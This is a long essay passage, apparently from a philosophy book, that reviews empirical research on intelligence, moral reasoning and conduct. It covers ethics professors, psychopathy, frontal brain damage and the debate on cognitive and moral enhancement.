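Cognitive ability also helps people lie. Quartz's *Psychologists say kids with the skills to succeed in life are better at lying too* describes an experiment in which young children could win sweets by deceiving an opponent. The children who learned to deceive fastest had better executive function, which includes self-control and attention, and a better grasp of what other people think. After ten days, the slowest group lied 41% of the time, while the others lied every time. The same understanding of other people might also help a child who wanted to comfort a friend.

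### How psychologists score moral reasoning

Lawrence Kohlberg, who began his research in the 1950s, tried to measure moral judgement. He told people about Heinz, whose wife is dying and who can't afford the drug that might save her, and asked whether Heinz should steal it. Kohlberg scored their reasons, whichever answer they gave. In his first two stages, people think about punishment and their own advantage. In the third, they think about being a good husband or neighbour, and in the fourth, about upholding the law. In the fifth, they appeal to rights that a fair society would protect, and in the sixth, to universal principles. He eventually stopped scoring the sixth stage because he found almost nobody who reasoned that way.

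In the 1970s James Rest turned this into a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test. It contains six stories, each with twelve considerations, and people rank the four most important. The first choice earns 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1, for a total of 60 over the six stories. The "P score" is the percentage of these points that go to considerations typical of the two highest stages. Someone who gives them 24 points scores 40%, about the average for American adults. Rest reported averages of about 22% for junior high school pupils, 42% for college students and 65% for doctoral students in moral philosophy and political science.

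P scores therefore rise with education. They also rise with intelligence, with correlations usually between 0.2 and 0.5. These correlations suggest that greater cognitive ability improves moral judgement, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?*, found that verbal ability accounted for most of the advantage that gifted adolescents had on the test. These adolescents may simply have understood the more abstract items better.

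In *The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning and Political Orientation* (1983), Nicholas Emler and colleagues asked students to take the test twice, once as themselves and once as a political radical. Right-wing students scored higher when they pretended to be radicals. They apparently already understood the supposedly advanced considerations but disagreed about their importance. Someone who thinks that Heinz's duty as a husband matters more than any general principle will score lower than a Kantian, and showing that the Kantian is right requires a moral argument.

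### From moral reasoning to conduct

Augusto Blasi reviewed about 75 studies in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), and roughly three-quarters of them found a relation between moral reasoning and behaviour. The relation was clearer for delinquency than for honesty, where many studies found none. He thought people are more likely to act on a moral judgement if being a moral person is central to how they see themselves, which a reasoning test doesn't measure.

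Geert Jan Stams and colleagues (2006) combined 50 studies in *The Moral Judgment of Juvenile Delinquents*. On average, delinquents reasoned at a lower stage than non-delinquents of their age, by 0.76 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average non-delinquent reasons better than about 78% of delinquents. The difference was smaller in studies that took account of intelligence and social class, but it did not disappear, so doing badly on tests in general doesn't fully explain it.

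Offending may still have caused the gap, because a boy who steals has a motive to adopt a morality that excuses stealing. He may also spend his time with friends, or with other boys in an institution, who all talk about right and wrong in terms of getting caught. Testing whether moral development predicts later offending reduces this problem. *Moral Development and Recidivism*, by Eveline van Vugt and colleagues (2011), combined 19 such studies with nearly 16,000 offenders. Those with more mature moral development reoffended less, but the correlation was only 0.11, so moral development accounted for about 1% of the variation in reoffending.

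### What ethics professors do

Professors of ethics spend their working lives on moral reasoning and are presumably good at it. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 of them, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. They first asked how good or bad various actions were, and then asked about the professors' own behaviour. The answers about eating the meat of mammals were as follows:

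| | Rated regularly eating it as bad | Ate it at their last evening meal | Ate it, among those who rated it bad | Ate it, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% | 27% | 52% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% | 28% | 37% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% | 23% | 51% |

Ethicists condemned meat three times as often as professors outside philosophy, but the researchers could not establish that they ate less of it. In every group, though, people who disapproved of meat ate it less often than people who didn't, which counts against the common use of this result to show that ethicists' opinions make no difference to what they do. If only 19% of the ethicists had disapproved, and those who disapproved and those who didn't had each eaten meat at the same rates as before, about 47% of the ethicists would have eaten meat instead of 37%. Oddly, the other philosophers ate the least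 meat, even though fewer of them disapproved than ethicists did. That may be chance, since each group had fewer than 200 people.

The figures also don't show whether the ethicists' moral views or their eating habits came first. Someone who has never much liked beef can condemn eating it without giving up anything they enjoy. More than a quarter of the ethicists who called eating meat bad had eaten some at their last dinner. They may have done what they thought was wrong, like Rakić when he took the seat on the bus, but some of them may have thought it only slightly bad, or excusable when a host had cooked it.

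These were the professors' own reports, which are not always reliable. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the same professors emails that seemed to come from students, and they report the results in a 2011 draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and received all three messages, only 31% replied to all three. Professors who thought it bad to ignore students answered 63% of the messages, while the rest answered 61%.

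*The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014) combined 17 measures, including voting, giving blood and slamming doors during conference talks. Ethicists behaved badly 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%. University libraries were missing 8.5% of their ethics books and 5.7% of their other philosophy books, though ethicists may not be the people who took them. The correlation between what professors said was right and what they did was about 0.2 in all three groups studied. Ethicists acted more consistently with their opinions than other professors did on voting, and less consistently on charity.

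Researchers later surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and found much the same, except that the ethicists were stricter about meat and reported eating less of it. A survey of 368 professors in mainland China also found few differences, with meat again one of the exceptions.

Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) argue in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* that these findings challenge the idea that intellectual reasoning has much power over conduct. They don't refute it. Ethicists may reason their way to true conclusions and not act on them, or they may use their skill to justify what they were going to do anyway. Schwitzgebel has also suggested that ethicists, like most people, take their standard of behaviour from those around them. In that case an ethicist's opinions could improve over decades while her conduct stayed similar to that of colleagues in other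 fields. The studies also compare one group of highly educated people with another, so they provide little evidence about whether differences in intelligence matter over a wider range.

### When teaching changed what students bought

There used to be very little evidence on whether ethics classes change behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two sets of data on student donations, which suggested no overall effect. He then tested the question with two other philosophers, including Peter Singer, who has argued for decades that people should give up meat. Schwitzgebel predicted that teaching would not change what students ate, and the other two predicted that it would.

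Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided four large philosophy classes at a Californian university into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat, and the other read an article by Singer on giving to charity. Each group discussed its article for fifty minutes and could also watch a video on the topic. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 in each group contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% in the group that had discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the other.

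Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong, but the experiment had weaknesses. The university filled paired classes almost at random in the spring but could not do so in the autumn. All the teachers in the meat group were vegetarians. A second test, in which students received vouchers for a campus restaurant, found no effect, though only a third of the students used them.

A follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), found that meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases among students who took the classes and stayed the same among those who did not. The fall was about as large when the teacher ate meat. In an experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues at another Californian college, economics students who learned about the effects of meat on health and the climate also bought less of it, but they had almost returned to their old habits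 by the end of the year.

So teaching can change what people do, at least for some weeks, but it is less clear that it does so by changing their moral judgement. In the first experiment, 43% of students in the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% in the other group. But students' opinions correlated only weakly, at −0.13, with how much meat they bought. Some may have changed their habits out of disgust, or because vegetarians in the class made eating less meat seem normal. Students who read Singer's article on charity were less inclined than the others to say they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries.

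In any case, the students encountered an argument, and perhaps some unpleasant facts, that they could already understand. They did not become more intelligent in those fifty minutes. A more intelligent being would not automatically spend time on such things, just as the tax lawyer with the doubled memory did not.

### Cooperation that pays

Intelligence has a larger effect on cooperation. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, grouped people by their scores on a reasoning test and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. According to a 2014 version of the study, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the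 groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but the higher-scoring groups came to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation in the others declined.

It would be easy to conclude that intelligent people are nicer. But a purely selfish player also has reason to cooperate if the game is likely to continue. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each player earns 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, and that someone who cheats a cooperator earns 5. Suppose also that the victim never cooperates again. If there is a 75% chance of another round after each one, a game lasts 4 rounds on average:

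- Cooperating throughout earns 4 × 3 = 12 points.
- Cheating at once earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining 3, which makes 8.

If the chance of another round is only 25%, a game lasts 1⅓ rounds on average. Cooperating then earns 4 points and cheating about 5.3, so the same selfish player should cheat. When Proto and colleagues made the game likely to end sooner, the more intelligent groups no longer cooperated more than the others. This is what one would expect if they had been better at seeing what was in their own interest. Someone who cooperated because they thought cheating was wrong would have had the same reason to cooperate in a short game.

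Groups of agreeable or conscientious people also cooperated more at first, but this effect faded. Intelligence may therefore matter more than good character for sustaining profitable cooperation, roughly as Kant expected of his devils.

People behave differently when they know that their partner is less able. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because the abler players trusted less able partners less. In another game, both players gain by making the same choice but each prefers a different one, like a couple deciding where to spend the evening together. When the difference at stake was small, the abler players tried to force the outcome they preferred. Knowing about a gap in ability was enough to make cooperation worse, even though the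 gap between two people is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a much greater mind.

### Able reasoners and unwelcome numbers

Giles of Rome thought that a bad will corrupts a person's judgement. Psychologists study a milder version of this, which they call motivated reasoning: people examine evidence less carefully when they like where it leads. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested whether mathematical ability protects against it in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which they circulated in 2013. They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy and then a table of results. For some people the table concerned a skin cream:

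| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

About 75% of those who used the cream improved (223 of 298), compared with about 84% of those who didn't (107 of 128). The cream seems to work because 223 is much the largest number. Most people misjudged whether it worked, and the more numerate did better.

Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns, with columns for whether crime rose or fell. For half of them, the researchers swapped the column labels so that the correct answer favoured the ban. Less numerate partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their side, and highly numerate partisans were 45 points more likely. The highly numerate had apparently stopped at the obvious answer when they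 liked it and worked out the percentages when they didn't.

If this held generally, it would count against the idea that cognitive enhancement improves moral judgement, because an enhanced mind would notice the flaws in opposing arguments but miss most of the flaws in its own. But later researchers have not confirmed that ability makes people more biased. In *Motivated Reasoning When Assessing the Effects of Refugee Intake*, Therese Lind and colleagues gave Swedes a similar task about refugees and crime, and found that more numerate people showed less motivated reasoning. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no link between the two among Americans in *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*.

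It can also be rational to check a surprising answer more carefully than an expected one. A pharmacist who reads that aspirin causes headaches should look at the figures again, and she might do so without caring which answer is true. Kahan's result still suggests that ability doesn't reliably remove bias, but the better later studies give less reason to think that ability increases it.

### Upbringing, income and the human range

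Several of these studies find that abler people behave somewhat better, but other differences between people could explain part of this. Wealthy parents can pay for good schools and safe neighbourhoods, and their children may then score higher on intelligence tests and also have less reason to steal. Thomas Frisell, Yudi Pawitan and Niklas Långström (2012) tried to separate these influences in *Is the Association Between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* They used records of 700,514 Swedish men who had taken an intelligence test for military service. Men with lower scores were more likely to have a conviction for violence, and adjusting for the family's social position made almost no difference. But when the researchers compared full brothers, who usually share a home and neighbourhood as well as parents, the association fell by nearly half,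 from −0.19 to −0.10.

A real difference between brothers remains, and intelligence could explain it without improving their moral judgement or motives. The more intelligent brother may find it easier to settle a quarrel by talking, or to get a job that he would lose if he went to prison. He may also be better at avoiding conviction. To show that he behaves better because he understands morality better, researchers would have to measure his moral understanding separately and rule out these other explanations.

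Even if greater intelligence were proven to improve moral reasoning or conduct in humans, the effect might not extend to beings far more intelligent than any human. Taller children in a primary school read better, mostly because they are older, but nobody would expect a child three metres tall to read exceptionally well. Extrapolating from intelligence tests is harder still, because an IQ score only measures how someone compares with other people of the same age. Psychologists have no observations that show what a score of 1,000 would mean or how honest someone with that score would be.

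Whether the pattern would continue in much abler beings depends on its cause. If abler people behave better because they notice more of how their actions affect others, a much abler being that cared about others might behave better still. But if they do so because they need partners, have jobs to lose and expect to be caught, the effect could vanish in a being that needed nobody and could not be caught. Most studies of honesty and crime can't show which explanation is right, because the participants all lived among people of roughly their own ability.

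## Psychopathy and brain damage as tests of the link between judgement and motivation

Most of the people in those studies cared about others at least a little, so the results don't show what someone who didn't care at all would do. A better test would be a person with a good mind and sound moral knowledge but no concern for others. Philosophers who argue about amoralists usually have to invent such a person. Some think that neurologists and prison psychologists have met real ones, among patients with damage to the front of the brain and among psychopaths. If so, people like Svavarsdóttir's Patrick exist, and someone can make a moral judgement without being motivated to act on it.

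### The patient EVR

The patient known as EVR was a happily married accountant who was good at his job. When he was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour, and the operation damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. His intelligence remained well above average, but he went bankrupt in a business venture his friends had advised against, lost several jobs and divorced twice. He could spend hours deciding where to have dinner. Antonio Damasio, one of the neurologists who studied him, called the condition "acquired sociopathy".

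Saver and Damasio (1991) tested whether EVR had lost his knowledge of how to behave. They gave him social problems to solve, such as how to make friends, and asked what might happen when someone is tempted to break a rule. They also asked him whether Heinz should steal the drug. He did at least as well as healthy people, and his reasoning about Heinz was at Kohlberg's fourth stage or a little higher.

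Adina Roskies (2003) used patients like EVR to argue against motivational internalism. Her argument is roughly as follows:

1. These patients learned what "right" and "wrong" mean before their injuries, and they still use the words correctly.
2. So when they call an action wrong, they are making a genuine moral judgement.
3. They lack the bodily responses that normally accompany motivation.
4. So a person can make a moral judgement and not be motivated by it.

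The evidence for premise 3 comes from skin conductance, a measure of tiny changes in sweating. Damasio and colleagues found that such patients hardly responded to disturbing pictures, such as those of mutilated bodies. But their responses returned when they had to describe the pictures aloud, so the patients had not lost them completely. Sweating is also a crude measure of motivation, since people do many things they think they ought to do, such as filling in tax returns, without visible emotion.

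Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine (2008) questioned premise 2. They argued that internalism concerns a person's judgement about what to do in their actual situation, whereas the tests measured judgements about other people in imaginary ones. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient much like EVR who listed many sensible ways of handling a problem and then said he still wouldn't know what to do. If that is typical, these patients often don't reach a judgement about what to do, so there is none to motivate them.

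EVR is also a poor example of someone who knows what is right and doesn't care. Neurologists in Damasio's group studied more than 25 patients whose frontal damage occurred in adulthood, and found that they generally did not steal or attack people. They harmed themselves more often than they harmed others. EVR's bankruptcy and the evenings he spent choosing restaurants seem to be failures to look after his own interests, which he presumably did care about.

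These patients' moral judgement is not entirely normal either. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave patients with this kind of damage a set of dilemmas, including one about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. The patients were more willing than others to endorse harming someone directly to save several lives. It is debatable whether this is a defect, since a utilitarian would say they were right.

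Michael Smith could accept everything Saver and Damasio found, because his version of internalism applies only to people who are practically rational, and EVR apparently wasn't. But the case does show that someone can be intelligent without being practically rational, since EVR kept nearly all the abilities that an intelligence test measures but could not run his own life.

### Damage in early childhood

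EVR had 35 years to learn about right and wrong before his brain was damaged. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and others reported on two people whose brains were damaged in infancy. A car ran over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a frontal tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable homes with college-educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally.

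The woman was 20 when the researchers studied her. Her teachers had thought her intelligent, but she stole from her family, lied constantly and was violent. The man, who was 23, had run up large debts, committed petty thefts and sometimes assaulted people. Each had a child and neglected it, and neither showed any guilt.

Both scored normally on tests of general intellectual ability. But unlike EVR, they reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as a typical ten-year-old does. They also thought of few ways to settle an ordinary quarrel. The researchers concluded that the two may never have acquired the knowledge that people injured as adults retain. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites later research in which brain damage at a younger age did less harm to general cognition but more to social and moral reasoning.

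One explanation is that children need certain feelings to learn moral judgement. A girl who snatches a toy and sees her friend cry may learn why snatching is wrong if the crying bothers her, but otherwise she may learn only that snatching makes adults angry. If this explanation is right, the claim about greater minds would have the causal order partly backwards, because a being would need some moral motivation before it could develop good moral judgement. This would fit the views of McDowell and Aristotle.

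Two patients can't establish this, however. In a card game, both kept choosing decks that paid well at first but lost money in the long run. They may therefore have had difficulty learning from any kind of reward and punishment, which may be how children usually learn moral rules, among other things. The researchers thought a different kind of teaching might have worked. Patients injured as adults make the same mistakes in the card game but can still explain why Heinz should or shouldn't steal, so the feelings may matter more for acquiring moral knowledge than for keeping it.

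### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

People with psychopathy are thought to lack empathy and remorse without any obvious loss of intelligence. Philippe Pinel, a French psychiatrist, described something similar in the early nineteenth century as "insanity without delirium", according to *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*. Psychologists now usually diagnose psychopathy with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which has 20 items, such as superficial charm, lack of remorse and a varied criminal record. An interviewer scores each item 0, 1 or 2, and the usual threshold for diagnosis is 30 out of 40.

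Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019) combined the research on psychopathy and intelligence in *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*, and found a correlation of −0.07 between the two. Intelligence therefore accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in psychopathy. Researchers who had measured the intelligence of London boys at the age of eight assessed 292 of them for psychopathy forty years later, and also found only weak links. So a lack of intelligence doesn't explain psychopathy, and being more intelligent does little to prevent it.

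It is harder to find out what psychopaths know about morality. James Blair (1995) gave ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in secure hospitals a task that psychologists had designed for children. Even three-year-olds say that talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but that pulling someone's hair would still be wrong. Psychologists call the first rule conventional and the second moral. The psychopaths tended not to make this distinction, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other offenders did when explaining why an action was wrong.

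They treated the conventional rules as moral ones, judging that talking in class was wrong even if the teacher allowed it. We might expect someone who didn't care about morality to make the opposite mistake and treat moral rules as conventional. Blair suggested that they wanted to show they had learned the rules, which would be understandable in people who hoped to be released.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove this incentive. They told 109 prisoners how many of the actions other people considered wrong even without a rule against them, and asked the prisoners to pick those out, so that condemning everything would no longer make a good impression. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners performed, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

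In *Psychopaths and blame*, Neil Levy (2014) objects that the new format made the task too easy. A prisoner who knows how many actions belong in each group can rank them by seriousness and split the list at that number, without understanding that some actions would be wrong whatever the authorities said. This criticism is fair, but it leaves only Blair's very small study as evidence that adult psychopaths lack this understanding.

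Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, compared 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders and 35 men from outside the hospital. Everyone answered 21 dilemmas similar to the footbridge dilemma. All three groups were less willing to harm someone by direct contact than by less personal means, such as flipping a switch, and their answers did not differ significantly.

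The title is stronger than this result supports. With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the researchers used a threshold of 26 points, below the usual 30. They also asked "Would you" do the action, which is a question about conduct rather than right and wrong. Tassy and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students both whether they would do an action and whether it was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits more often said that they would harm one person to save others, but they were no more likely to call it acceptable. The Dutch researchers were looking for this gap between judgement and choice, although here it appeared in students' questionnaire answers about imaginary emergencies.

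*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies, with 4,376 participants in total. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that the true figure may be lower, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The measures did not include Blair's task. For the dilemmas, the paper counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of deficiency, so a sincere utilitarian would have raised the correlation.

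These tests may also miss important moral judgements. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles and reveal little about how people judge causing distress. When they asked about distress separately, they did find a difference related to psychopathy. A man might understand the arguments about trolley problems and still not see why it is so bad to frighten his wife.

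### What philosophers have made of psychopaths

Shaun Nichols (2002) used evidence about psychopaths to argue against moral rationalism, the view that reason requires us to be moral, so that a fully rational person could not be indifferent to morality. He offered two arguments, which awkwardly depend on different facts.

In the first, he described to students a psychopath who kills people for their money and says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Most of the students thought this man really understood that it was wrong. Nichols concluded that our ordinary idea of moral judgement does not require motivation. An internalist can make the inverted-commas reply, that the man knows only what other people call wrong. Researchers can partly test for the difference between people's own moral judgements and their knowledge of other people's. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study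 that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

Nichols's second argument relies on Blair's finding that psychopaths don't properly distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Young children do, although they reason much less well than adults. Nichols therefore thinks that psychopaths lack an emotional response to suffering, and that moral judgement depends partly on this response. But if psychopaths' moral judgement is defective, they can't be examples of people who judge well but don't care, so Roskies was wise to choose patients like EVR instead.

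Kennett and Fine took the defect as a reason to keep internalism. If psychopaths don't grasp why hurting people differs from breaking a dress code, they aren't making full moral judgements, so their indifference isn't a counterexample. This reply was stronger when Blair's result was the main evidence. Since the work of Aharoni and colleagues, internalists who still say that psychopaths don't really judge need evidence other than their indifference, because otherwise internalism becomes true by definition.

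Kennett also argued in "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002) that a lack of empathy isn't psychopaths' main problem. Many autistic people have trouble telling what others feel, yet are very conscientious. She thinks they are conscientious because they care about acting for good reasons, much as Kant recommended, and that psychopaths don't care about this. Her argument shows that people can be good even if they have trouble telling what others feel, but not that they can be good without sympathy, because many autistic people are upset by another person's distress once they recognise it.

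In "Moral Unreason" (2005), Heidi Maibom argued that the fault lies in psychopaths' practical reason. They often fail to take the steps their own goals require. In one experiment, a card game paid out less and less often, and psychopaths kept playing after other prisoners had stopped. If psychopaths are practically irrational, they are no more of a problem for Smith than EVR is.

However, psychopaths did about as well as the others in that game when the experimenters made them wait five seconds before each card. That looks more like a problem with attention than an inability to reason about what to do. Poor practical reasoning also doesn't seem enough to make anyone callous. Patients like EVR do badly in such card games and manage their lives terribly, but they rarely set out to hurt anyone. If a man plans a robbery carefully but doesn't care what happens to the cashier, something other than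 poor practical reasoning must explain his indifference.

### Doubts about the diagnosis

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, doubts that psychopathy is a genuine disorder. In 2020, he, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reviewed research that used Hare's checklist and argued that the research doesn't support the common belief that people with high scores are unusually dangerous, untreatable and without conscience. The 2013 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual does not list psychopathy as a separate personality disorder, as *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* notes, but many forensic psychiatrists still use the checklist.

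Only four of the 20 items used to diagnose psychopathy directly concern missing moral feelings: lack of remorse, shallow emotions, callousness and failure to accept responsibility. Someone who scored 0 on all four and 2 on each of the others would have 16 × 2 = 32 points and count as a psychopath. That combination must be rare, but it shows that two people with the same diagnosis can have quite different problems. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that different components of psychopathy were related to moral decisions in opposite ways, which would help to explain why studies of total scores disagree.

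A single person who sincerely judged that he should help, yet felt no motivation to do so, would be a counterexample to the strictest internalism, whatever his diagnosis. But the studies report group averages, which can't show that any one participant was such a person. EVR's test results don't show that he was one either, if he often reached no verdict about his own situation. The real cases therefore make an amoralist easier to believe in, but they don't settle the dispute.

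The evidence better supports a more modest conclusion, that someone can answer moral questions normally and still behave very badly. The Dutch study supports this even if psychopathy doesn't exist, because all 37 offenders had committed serious crimes, including murder and sexual offences, and as a group they answered the dilemmas much like the 35 other men. Some offenders may have had moral motivation but given in to anger or desire, so we can't tell from the study whether they lacked that motivation or failed to act on it. The study still gives us reason not to infer how a much more intelligent being would behave from its answers to trolley dilemmas.

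The cases give less reason to expect that greater intelligence would make a being callous. EVR, Anderson's two patients and perhaps some psychopaths lacked something most people have, but none of them lost it by becoming more intelligent. A person whose cognitive enhancement left their feelings intact might be as kind as before. But if Anderson's patients show that people need certain feelings to learn moral judgement, an enhancement that weakened those feelings would do the most harm to a child.

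## The dispute over cognitive and moral enhancement since 2008

In "The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement" (2008), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making everyone more intelligent might be dangerous if people can be intelligent without caring about anyone else. They wanted scientists to look for ways to improve people's motives with drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods, which they later called moral bioenhancement. John Harris replied in "Moral Enhancement and Freedom" (2010) that education and cognitive enhancement are the reliable way to make people better. Both sides had ordinary people in mind, not post-persons, but they were arguing about two of the steps that the claim about greater minds depends on, that greater capacity improves judgement and that better judgement improves motivation.

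### The malicious few

Harris quotes the five claims in which Persson and Savulescu summed up their argument. In outline:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows small groups or even individuals to harm millions of people, for example with nuclear or biological weapons.
3. In a huge population some people will be immoral enough to want to do this, unless humanity undergoes extensive moral enhancement.
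4. Nobody can yet provide enough moral enhancement to prevent it, and nobody is likely to soon.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes it more so until effective moral enhancement arrives.

They added that if anyone develops safe and effective moral enhancement, it should be compulsory.

On this argument, cognitive enhancement could improve the conduct of nearly everyone who received it and still increase the danger, because the few who wanted to do harm would have better science to use. They would not need to be clever themselves. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, mention Australian scientists who accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed almost every infected mouse. Their study appeared on the internet, where anyone who hoped to do the same with smallpox could read it.

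Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in ten million would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one. The risk then depends on how many people have the means, and the last column shows the effect of a moral enhancement that halves the proportion of malicious people:

| People with the means | Chance that at least one uses them | The same after moral enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
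| 1 million | about 10% | about 5% |
| 100 million | over 99.99% | about 99% |

Halving the proportion of malicious people reduces the risk a good deal while such weapons are rare, but hardly at all once they are common. If 100 million people could build one, moral enhancement would have to reform about 99% of the malicious to bring the risk back to 10%. Harris similarly objects that Persson and Savulescu hope to eliminate a risk with something that would at best reduce malevolence.

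He also thought their first claim absurd. They had pointed to the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007 and said that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in so short a time. Harris answered with the passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in 2009. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that such opportunities are very rare, whereas most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card but stands only if nearly all the cards stay in place. Their reply seems right, at least about opportunities. Vaccination has saved an enormous number of people, but the campaign that eradicated smallpox took ten years, and terrorists could probably spread a modified virus through the world's airports much faster.

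Harris is more persuasive when he says that malice isn't the only danger. He quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots. A kind but careless technician could release a virus by accident, and cognitive enhancement might do more than moral enhancement to prevent that. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence is a serious problem, and claim only that moral enhancement is needed to remove the danger, not that it would be enough.

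### The remedy needs the same science

Persson and Savulescu feared the scientific progress that cognitive enhancement would bring. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton (2010) pointed out that scientists would need that progress to develop powerful moral enhancements, so holding back the science to keep it from malicious people would also hold back the treatment for malice. Fenton concluded that Persson and Savulescu had overstated the risks of cognitive enhancement and undervalued its benefits, and that it might save us. Harris added that waiting also does harm, because people die every day from causes that faster research might have prevented.

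Persson and Savulescu answered Fenton in *The turn for ultimate harm* (2011) and Harris in *Getting moral enhancement right*. In their reply to Harris, they deny that they ever recommended waiting. They had said that progress was worse "in one respect", not worse overall, and they agree that delaying research that might lead to moral bioenhancement would make no sense. They ask why we can't have both cognitive and moral enhancement, with some of the faster research going towards better motives.

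This position is sensible but milder than some of their earlier writing. Harris quotes a 2008 passage in which they say that a moral enhancement of everybody would have to accompany cognitive enhancement to eliminate the risk. The milder version gives nobody a reason to refuse cognitive enhancement today and is mostly a recommendation about how to spend research money.

### Better motives, or fewer false beliefs

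In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) proposes that a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way she can reasonably expect to give her morally better motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had. He takes a motive to be a mental or neural state that will make a person act unless an opposing motive stops it. He doesn't claim that someone with better motives will necessarily act better or have a better character. His definition allows for enhancement by education as well as by drugs.

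Philosophers disagree about whether good motives come from correct reasoning, sympathy, or a mixture of the two. Douglas avoids this dispute by looking for emotions that interfere with all of these, which he calls counter-moral emotions. His examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. The aversion may make it hard for a person to sympathise with members of those groups, and may also bias his attempts to weigh their claims fairly. Weakening such an emotion could therefore improve a person's motives on any plausible moral theory, at least in some circumstances. The qualification matters because aggression is occasionally useful, for example when someone has to stop an attack in the street.

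Harris doubts that racial aversion is a gut reaction like the fear of spiders. He thinks it probably rests on false beliefs about the group, or on a failure to see what is wrong with generalising from a few cases. If so, the obvious remedy is education and better reasoning, perhaps helped by cognitive enhancement. He points out that racism has declined dramatically in the last hundred years without any biological treatment.

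This argument that greater mental capacity improves moral judgement is a good one where prejudice depends on a factual mistake. The history supports it less well, because Harris's list of what reduced racism includes public disapproval and legislation. A landlord who lets rooms to people of every race because he fears a fine may still hold his grandfather's opinions about race. Harris also says that the most important thing about our prejudices is to recognise them, learn to be ashamed of them and not act on them, but only recognising them is a matter of knowledge.

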